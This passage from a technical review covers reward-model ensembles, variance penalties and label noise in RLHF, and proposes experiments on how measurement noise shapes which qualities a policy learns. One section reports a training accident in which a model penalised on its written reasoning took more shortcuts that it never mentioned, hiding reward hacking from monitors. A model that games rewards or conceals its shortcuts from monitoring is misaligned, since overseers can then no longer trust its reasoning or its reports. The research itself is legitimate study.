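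$$r_k(x, y) \approx c_k(x) + w_{k1}q_1(x, y) + w_{k2}q_2(x, y) + \dots$$

The members can differ in the constant $c_k$ or in any of the weights. Suppose three reward models give the plain Everest answer 12, 9 and 6 points, and the confident answer 11, 8 and 5. The ensemble variance is 6 for each answer, yet all three score the plain answer 1 point higher.

*RewardUQ* (2026) warns that such offsets, which don't affect the training loss, can inflate uncertainty estimates, and that developers often fail to correct for them. To correct for them, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

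The difference is large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured disagreement among ten reward models on four parts of RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, on a scale from 1 to 20 points.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of the accepted response's lead over the rejected one |
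|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Safety has the highest variance in raw scores, but chat has the highest variance in leads. If a reward model's errors on the two responses were unrelated, the variance in leads (second column) would be about twice the variance in raw scores (first column). It is much lower than that, so most of the variation in raw scores moves both responses' scores together and does not affect which response wins.

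The second column shows that the reward models disagree least about reasoning. Low variance doesn't necessarily mean low noise, so this may not contradict the usual assumption that correctness is hard to judge. The models might all recognize the better answer, or none of them might be able to tell the answers apart. With a variance of 0.09, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. If the correct answer leads by 3 points on average, practically every reward model prefers it, but if it leads by 0.1 points, more than a third prefer the wrong answer.

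The ten reward models were also very similar. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, froze it, and trained ten small output layers on top. Each layer had only 2,048 weights and took the same internal representation as input, so if that representation doesn't encode a factual error, none of the ten can detect it. The variance among them reflects only differences in how they weight that representation. Even with more varied reward models, the table would compare types of prompt rather than qualities of the responses, since the accepted response in a chat may be better in accuracy, tone and length at once.

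### Estimating each reward model's weight on a quality

The multitask prediction requires the variance of the reward weight on one quality across the members. Researchers can estimate this variance by changing that quality in a set of responses and measuring how much each member's scores change.

Rewriting may change more than the intended feature, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites instead of a rewrite and its original. *RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately trivial example. A language model rewrote a text that began with a vowel so that it began with a consonant, but also fixed its typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When the language model rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. The consonant therefore did not cause the 2-point gain, although comparing the first rewrite with the original would have suggested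 that it did. *RATE* suggests that much of the apparent reward for length may come from the same error.

To estimate each reward model's weight on lists, a researcher could have a language model rewrite each response as a list and then turn the list back into prose. The weight is the reward model's average score for the lists minus its average score for the prose. To estimate the weight on accuracy, the language model should replace a correct fact with a plausible false one and then restore it. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on ordinary responses puts the weights on a common scale.

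Five reward models might then have these weights:

| Quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.076 |

If the base policy's responses vary equally in accuracy and in their use of lists, a policy trained on the plain average should increase both equally. A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement should increase accuracy less than it increases the use of lists. Comparing the two policies would show whether aversion to noise changes which qualities grow, without confusing that effect with differences in the qualities' average weights or in how easily the policy can change them.

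The estimates need many responses. If the effect of a list on the score varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1, 100 responses give each weight a standard error of 0.1. Sampling error could then add 0.01 to the variance, which is more than the real variance for lists. With 2,500 responses, it would add at most 0.0004. Rewriting that many responses is cheap enough, since *RATE* reports that rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the rewritten versions cost about $60.

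Researchers can estimate the weights of some qualities without rewriting responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt from policies trained with different random seeds, and estimated how much the reward rose with the logarithm of length. This is easier than rewriting but measures the weight less reliably, because longer responses may also be more detailed or accurate.

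The weights may change as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models and a stronger one rewarded length almost equally on responses from before reinforcement learning. Estimates from those responses could not explain the excess reward that longer responses earned later. Reward models in an ensemble might likewise agree about ordinary lengths but disagree about very long responses, so researchers should repeat the estimates on responses from later in training.

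### What variance penalties have achieved

Coste and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges, got good results from their variance penalty, which makes the policy risk-averse. In best-of-n sampling, quality did not decline with the penalty, even with 12,500 responses, whereas it did decline with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the penalty prevented a decline when they combined it with a KL coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

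The benefit over a plain average is less consistent. The table shows results for the largest ensembles in three studies. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance.

| Experiment | One reward model | Plain average | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues: best-of-64 summaries that beat the starting policy's | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
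| Eisenstein and colleagues: best-of-32 dialogue responses that beat the starting policy's | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Afrin and Shihab: correct math answers chosen from 32 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Coste and colleagues: responses after reinforcement learning that beat those of policies trained on one reward model | – | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging accounts for most of the improvement in the first three rows. The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one question out of 120. The penalty clearly helped only in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments on dialogue, it made little difference for large reward models. For the smallest ones, at a low KL coefficient, it reduced the final score from 1.22 to 0.64, though both scores were better than the −0.35 from a single reward model.

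Banerjee and colleagues tested the penalty without averaging. In each training run, one of 20 reward models provided the reward, and the other 19 were used only to estimate that reward's variance. The researchers then used a separate reward model to judge how often the trained policy was worse than the one it started from. For a policy with 7 billion parameters that had moved far from its starting point, the trained policy was worse in 64% of cases with ordinary training, 62% with the variance penalty, and 5% with a method that divides the reward by its variance. The researchers estimate that these figures are precise to about 10 percentage points, so the first two are indistinguishable, but the third is clearly lower.

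Division works differently. In one example, response A scores 2 points above average with a variance of 4, and response B scores 0.5 points above average with a variance of 0.25.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the average response | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lead minus 0.1 times the variance | 1.6 | 0.475 |
| Lead minus the variance | −2 | 0.25 |
| Lead divided by the variance | 0.5 | 2 |

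A weak penalty barely changes the comparison, but a strong one drives the policy away from A, even though A is probably better than average. Division favors B but still treats A as an improvement. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations with 50 possible responses, the strong penalty raised the chance of ending up worse off from 16% to 29%, while their method for using the variance lowered it to about 6%.

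Division depends on a good estimate of the variance. In another simulation, estimating the variance from three reward models gave worse results than ignoring uncertainty, while estimating it from five gave better results. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) instead multiplied the KL penalty by each response's variance. For each combination of policy and reward model, they trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary one, and their method gave more consistent results across runs.

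### Do penalties favor the qualities that reward models agree on?

In theory, disagreement among reward models does predict which behaviors grow, but a penalty on the variance of their scores has little effect until optimization is strong. The penalty discourages both increases and decreases in a disputed quality, so at first it doesn't favor either.

The results below apply the earlier formula for growth under a variance penalty to the five reward models' weights on lists and accuracy. Growth is in standard deviations, assuming independent, normally distributed qualities and a penalty coefficient of $\lambda = 0.5$.

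| | Growth in lists | Growth in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimization ($\beta = 1$), no variance penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak optimization, variance penalty | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Strong optimization ($\beta = 0.2$), no variance penalty | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Strong optimization, variance penalty | 2.45 | 1.81 |

Dividing by the variance has an effect from the start. If the reward models disagree only about the weights, the covariance rule implies that two equally rewarded qualities initially grow at rates inversely proportional to the standard deviations of their weights. Lists would then grow about 4.4 times as fast as accuracy. A developer who used this method to make training safer could therefore produce the pattern that the multitask model predicts, in which accuracy is neglected because the reward models disagree about how much to reward it.

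The published experiments don't test whether disagreement predicts which behaviors grow, because they report overall quality rather than the growth of separate qualities. Eisenstein and colleagues did track lists, length and copying, but only for the plain average. Coste and colleagues found that ensemble variance rose by about 20% with the penalty and by a factor of about 2.5 with the plain average. The penalty kept the policy close to responses that the reward models agreed about, but Coste and colleagues did not measure which qualities it held back.

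A penalty may also affect several qualities at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which sycophantic and overlong responses that exploited a reward model had almost the same internal representation in that model. In that research, a policy optimized to exploit one of these biases also increased the other. If reward models that overvalue length also tend to overvalue sycophancy, a penalty for disagreement about length will restrain both.

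The few sample responses that Coste and colleagues printed suggest that penalties don't help much with facts. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. A policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The policy trained on the plain average also avoided the repetition, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement in style. Reward models that can't check the distance may give the right and wrong figures almost the same score, which leaves little disagreement to penalize.

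## What happens when the noise on one quality is changed on purpose?

An experiment could isolate the effect of noise by making raters' judgments of one quality noisier, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how each quality changed in training. Comparing different qualities, such as lists with accuracy or length with jargon, can't isolate it, because they also differ in how much people value them and how easily a policy can change them. No published study appears to have run such an experiment. The closest ones add random errors to all the labels, correct errors in labels for a single quality, or change what the reward measures.

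### Random errors in every label

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on clean preference labels and another on labels with 30% randomly reversed. They then trained a policy with each one, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The clean-label policy kept improving and finished with a win rate of 74.3%. The noisy-label policy got worse late in training, finished at 48.7%, and moved farther from the base policy in KL divergence.

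Random reversals alone should have kept that policy closer to the base policy. If a response would win with probability $p$, reversing 30% of the labels changes this to $0.3 + 0.4p$. A response with a one-point lead in reward then wins 59% of comparisons instead of 73%, so the reward model learns a lead of only 0.37 points. A three-point lead shrinks to 0.76 points. These smaller differences weaken optimization at a fixed $\beta$. The larger KL divergence suggests that the noisy reward model had also memorized some of the wrong labels, and that the policy exploited the resulting errors. This fits selection on error better than it fits the multitask model.

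The damage from wrong labels depended on the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 66.5% to 64.4%. In Skywork-Reward, a curated dataset about half the size, reversing the same proportion lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 60.6%. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that mislabeling 15% of the pairs lowered the true reward for every training algorithm tested.

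Zhang and colleagues also report separate results for prompts that test helpfulness and prompts that test harmlessness. With direct preference optimization, reversing 20% of the labels lowered the win rate from 86.0% to 83.5% on the helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on the harmlessness prompts. Each margin above 50% shrank by about 7%, as expected if noise shrinks all reward weights together. But both drops are small enough to be due to chance, and they come from different prompts rather than from two qualities of the same responses.

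The random label errors in these experiments are a rough substitute for noise on a single quality if raters take their impressions at face value, because noise on any one quality then shrinks all the reward weights together. The substitution doesn't work for raters who discount the qualities they see poorly.

Random reversals are a rough substitute for human misperception because they affect easy comparisons as often as close ones, whereas people who misperceive a quality mostly get close comparisons wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* whether it matters which comparisons are mislabeled. Simulated robots learned to move using labels from a program that compared pairs of movements, and the researchers reversed 10–40% of those labels. In some runs they chose the labels at random, and in others they concentrated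 the errors in pairs with certain features, such as a large difference in the force applied at the joints. For a walking robot, errors linked to force did less harm than the same number of random errors, and the gap widened as the errors became more common. Some other kinds of feature-linked errors did more harm than random ones.

The share of wrong labels therefore predicts the damage poorly. But Li and colleagues measured each robot's total reward, so their results don't show whether a robot that learned from errors about force used more or less force.

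### Fewer errors about safety

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for noisy labels and then measured one quality after training. They took labels of whether responses were harmful, kept 5% clean, and added errors to the rest at rates that varied by response. Their method uses the clean labels to estimate how likely each of the others is to be wrong, then adjusts the training loss accordingly.

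If safe and unsafe responses each get the wrong label 20% of the time, the adjustment counts a "safe" label as 1.33 instead of 1, and an "unsafe" label as −0.33 instead of 0. A response that is really safe then averages $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33 = 1$, and one that is really unsafe averages 0. The errors cancel out on average if the estimated error rates are right.

Pan and colleagues compared their method with uncorrected training and with four earlier correction methods (FasTEN, NDX, SelectiveRM and TrainRef). They used the resulting reward models to train two policies with GRPO. The table shows how much of the variance in clean labels each reward model predicted, and how safely the policies then responded to harmful requests on the HarmBench test.

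| Correction | Variance in clean labels predicted | Safety score, Qwen3-8B | Safety score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.665 | 0.522 |
| FasTEN | 73% | 0.689 | 0.611 |
| NDX | 76% | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| SelectiveRM | 77% | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| TrainRef | 77% | 0.749 | 0.667 |
| CleanRM | 80% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The more accurately a reward model measured safety, the safer both policies became. The methods rank in the same order on two other safety tests. This is good evidence that a quality grows more when the reward model measures it better, but the multitask model and selection on error both predict that. Their predictions differ for the other qualities, which Pan and colleagues did not track. The policies might have become safer partly by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The reward also covered only safety, so the experiment could not show whether noise shifts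 a policy from one rewarded quality to another.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports how noise affected response length, which the reward didn't cover. The models were trained on problems with checkable answers. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, responses from a model trained on clean data averaged 1,343 tokens, while those from models trained on noisy data were over 300 tokens shorter. The paper suggests that noisy rewards penalize complex exploration.

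A weaker incentive would explain the result without any penalty. Long reasoning is rewarded here only because it makes a correct answer more likely. If long attempts are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%, long attempts score 0.2 points more on average. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random reduces that advantage to 0.08 points. Noise on one quality can therefore hold back any behavior that improves that quality. In preference training, by contrast, noise about accuracy could make responses longer if raters take length as a sign of accuracy.

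### Rewards that a program can compute

If policies neglect qualities because they are measured noisily, making one quality exactly measurable should make a policy pursue it at the expense of qualities that still have to be judged. A translation experiment in *MO-GRPO* (2025) seems to fit this prediction. Ordinary GRPO over-optimized a computed readability score, while the translations scored worse on BLEURT, a model that imitates human judgments of translation quality.

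But the paper attributes the imbalance to the rewards' variances. In a simpler test with three rewards of variance 10, 1 and 0.1, GRPO learned the second and third slowly or not at all. GRPO adds the rewards together before dividing by their standard deviation, so if the three are independent, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the first counts ten times as much as one in the third. The paper's method puts the rewards on the same scale before adding them. With that change, the policy learned all three rewards, and in the translation task BLEURT no longer fell, even though it measured quality no more precisely.

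Making a quality checkable usually changes more than the noise in its measurement. A fact-checking program would also remove the raters' bias toward confident answers, and developers might give its results more weight than raters had given accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples didn't isolate the effect of noise either, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward for factual support ignored informativeness rather than measuring it noisily.

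### A penalty that missed silent shortcuts

An accident at Google shows how behavior can move toward what training doesn't measure. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

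If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of these were silent, up from 11, and 80 were mentioned, down from 89. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but discussed them much less.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less. It doesn't show that the penalty made them more common, because they might have become more common anyway as the model learned what earned reward.

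The change here was in coverage, not noise. For example, if a one-point penalty catches 90% of the shortcuts a model mentions and 20% of those it doesn't, the average penalty is 0.9 points for a mentioned shortcut and 0.2 for an unmentioned one. The model therefore gains by not mentioning its shortcuts. Random error centred on zero would leave both averages at one point, so the model would gain nothing by staying silent. The accident resembles Holmström and Milgrom's example of a homeowner who could measure a contractor's punctuality but not the care taken over the work.

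Their solution was to pay the contractor a fixed fee, and Google's usual policy is similar. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, so that written reasoning remains useful for detecting misbehavior. A model has less reason to distort its reasoning if it isn't rewarded for what it writes there.

Wang and Huang propose experiments on their own version of the multitask model. These would vary how many qualities the evaluation covers, the reward weights, the policy's total effort and the number of tools it can use, but they would not vary the noise either.

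### Designing a direct test

Simulated raters would allow a direct test of the multitask prediction, because researchers can set how much each rater values a quality and how accurately the rater perceives it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates feedback by adding noise to a known reward, so raters choose the worse option more often as the noise increases. For this test, researchers would instead add noise to a single quality, before the rater combines the qualities into an overall judgment.

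A base policy would first write several responses to each of many questions with known answers. Every version of the experiment would use the same pairs of responses and change only the labels, which keeps the variances and correlations of the qualities fixed. The base policy should get each question right only some of the time, since otherwise training can hardly change its accuracy.

Programs would then measure each response's qualities by comparing the answer with the correct one, counting list markers, and using a classifier to rate how confident the tone is. After training, researchers should measure tone with a different classifier, because the policy may have learned to exploit the first one's errors.

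The simulated raters would choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same true weights throughout. Noise would enter in three ways:

1. Raters misperceive one quality, with a new random error for each judgment, and take their impressions at face value.
2. Raters make the same random errors but discount them.
3. Raters make an error that depends on the wording of the response, such as its use of certain irrelevant words. The error averages zero over the base policy's responses but is the same whenever a rater judges the same text.

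The third version is necessary because selection on error requires an error that the reward model can learn.

For raters who discount, the two equations from the earlier example with accuracy and confidence extend to any number of qualities:

$$w_{\text{discounted}} = (\Sigma + V)^{-1}\,\Sigma\, w.$$

Here $w$ lists the rater's true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the qualities, and $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. Without noise, $V$ is zero and the weights don't change.

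Suppose raters give accuracy and lists a weight of 1 each and confidence a weight of 0. All three qualities are normally distributed with variance 1. Confidence correlates with accuracy at 0.5, but neither correlates with lists. Researchers then add an error of variance 1 to the measurement of accuracy alone. The table shows how much each quality should grow, in standard deviations, if training always stops at the KL divergence that a noiseless reward would reach with $\beta = 1$.

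| Error in accuracy | True accuracy | Confidence | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New for each judgment, taken at face value | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New for each judgment, discounted | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Tied to the wording | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Discounting shifts the policy from accuracy to lists, as the multitask model predicts. It also makes confidence grow more, because raters use confidence to guess at accuracy. An error tied to the wording produces the pattern of selection on error, in which all three qualities grow 18% less while perceived accuracy grows by 1.63. If raters take new errors at face value, noise should make no difference at a fixed KL divergence.

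The distortion index predicts the same results as the multitask model if researchers calculate it from the fitted reward weights. To check whether these weights explain the whole effect of discounting, they could train another policy on a noiseless sum of the three qualities, with weights of 0.43 on accuracy, 0.29 on confidence and 1 on lists. If accuracy fell further behind with the learned reward than with this sum, noise would also be affecting accuracy in some way other than through the weights.

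A reward model's preference for simple features when data is limited can also inflate lists. Researchers could test for this by moving the noise from accuracy to lists. If the reward model is discounting the noisier quality, the result should reverse, with accuracy growing by 1.26 and lists by only 0.63. If it lacks data instead, accuracy should grow less than lists whichever quality is noisy, and the effect should fade as the number of comparisons increases.

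### How many qualities are enough

An easier approach would be to measure how noisily people judge several qualities and check whether the less noisy ones grow more. *HelpSteer2* has ratings of five qualities, which is too few because only the exact predicted order or its exact reverse would be significant at the 5% level. Five qualities can come out in 120 orders, so one of those two would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. If just two neighboring qualities trade places, the probability of a result at least that extreme rises to 8.3%.

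The five qualities are unlikely to come out in perfect order even if the prediction is right. Suppose each quality's expected growth exceeds that of the next noisier one by one standard deviation of the random variation in growth. Noise and growth would then be strongly correlated, at about 0.8 in magnitude, but a test that required a perfect order would still miss the effect 75% of the time. Researchers who committed in advance to testing only the predicted direction could also accept an order with one swap between neighbors, at a significance level of 4.2%.

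More qualities make the test much less demanding:

| Number of qualities | Smallest rank correlation significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

Researchers would need about 15 qualities for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and over 30 for a correlation of 0.5. It may be hard to find that many reasonably distinct qualities.

Adding noise on purpose is more efficient because researchers can compare each quality's growth with and without the added noise, so differences in how easy the qualities are to change matter less. Five qualities are still slightly too few to support a general conclusion from the direction of the changes alone, since all five would move the same way by chance 6.25% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight.

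Each comparison also needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. If a quality's growth varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, six runs with noise and six without would probably be enough to detect a difference of 0.2. In the example above, discounting should reduce the growth of accuracy by more than that, 0.31. At six runs each, testing eight qualities with three kinds of error, plus a noiseless version, would take 150 runs, nearly three times as many as in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment. Researchers could first try best-of-n, which requires training the reward models but not the policies.

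Testing whether people discount noisy impressions requires human raters rather than simulated ones. Researchers could give raters a fact-checker's verdict on each answer, reversing a random 5% of the verdicts for one group and 30% for another. Reversing "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts equally often adds noise without favoring a confident tone. The researchers would tell half of each group how often the verdicts are wrong. If people discount noisy impressions, raters told that 30% of the verdicts are wrong should rely less on them and more on tone than raters told that 5% are wrong. Raters who aren't told the error rate should trust the verdicts about equally in both groups, unless they notice the mistakes themselves.
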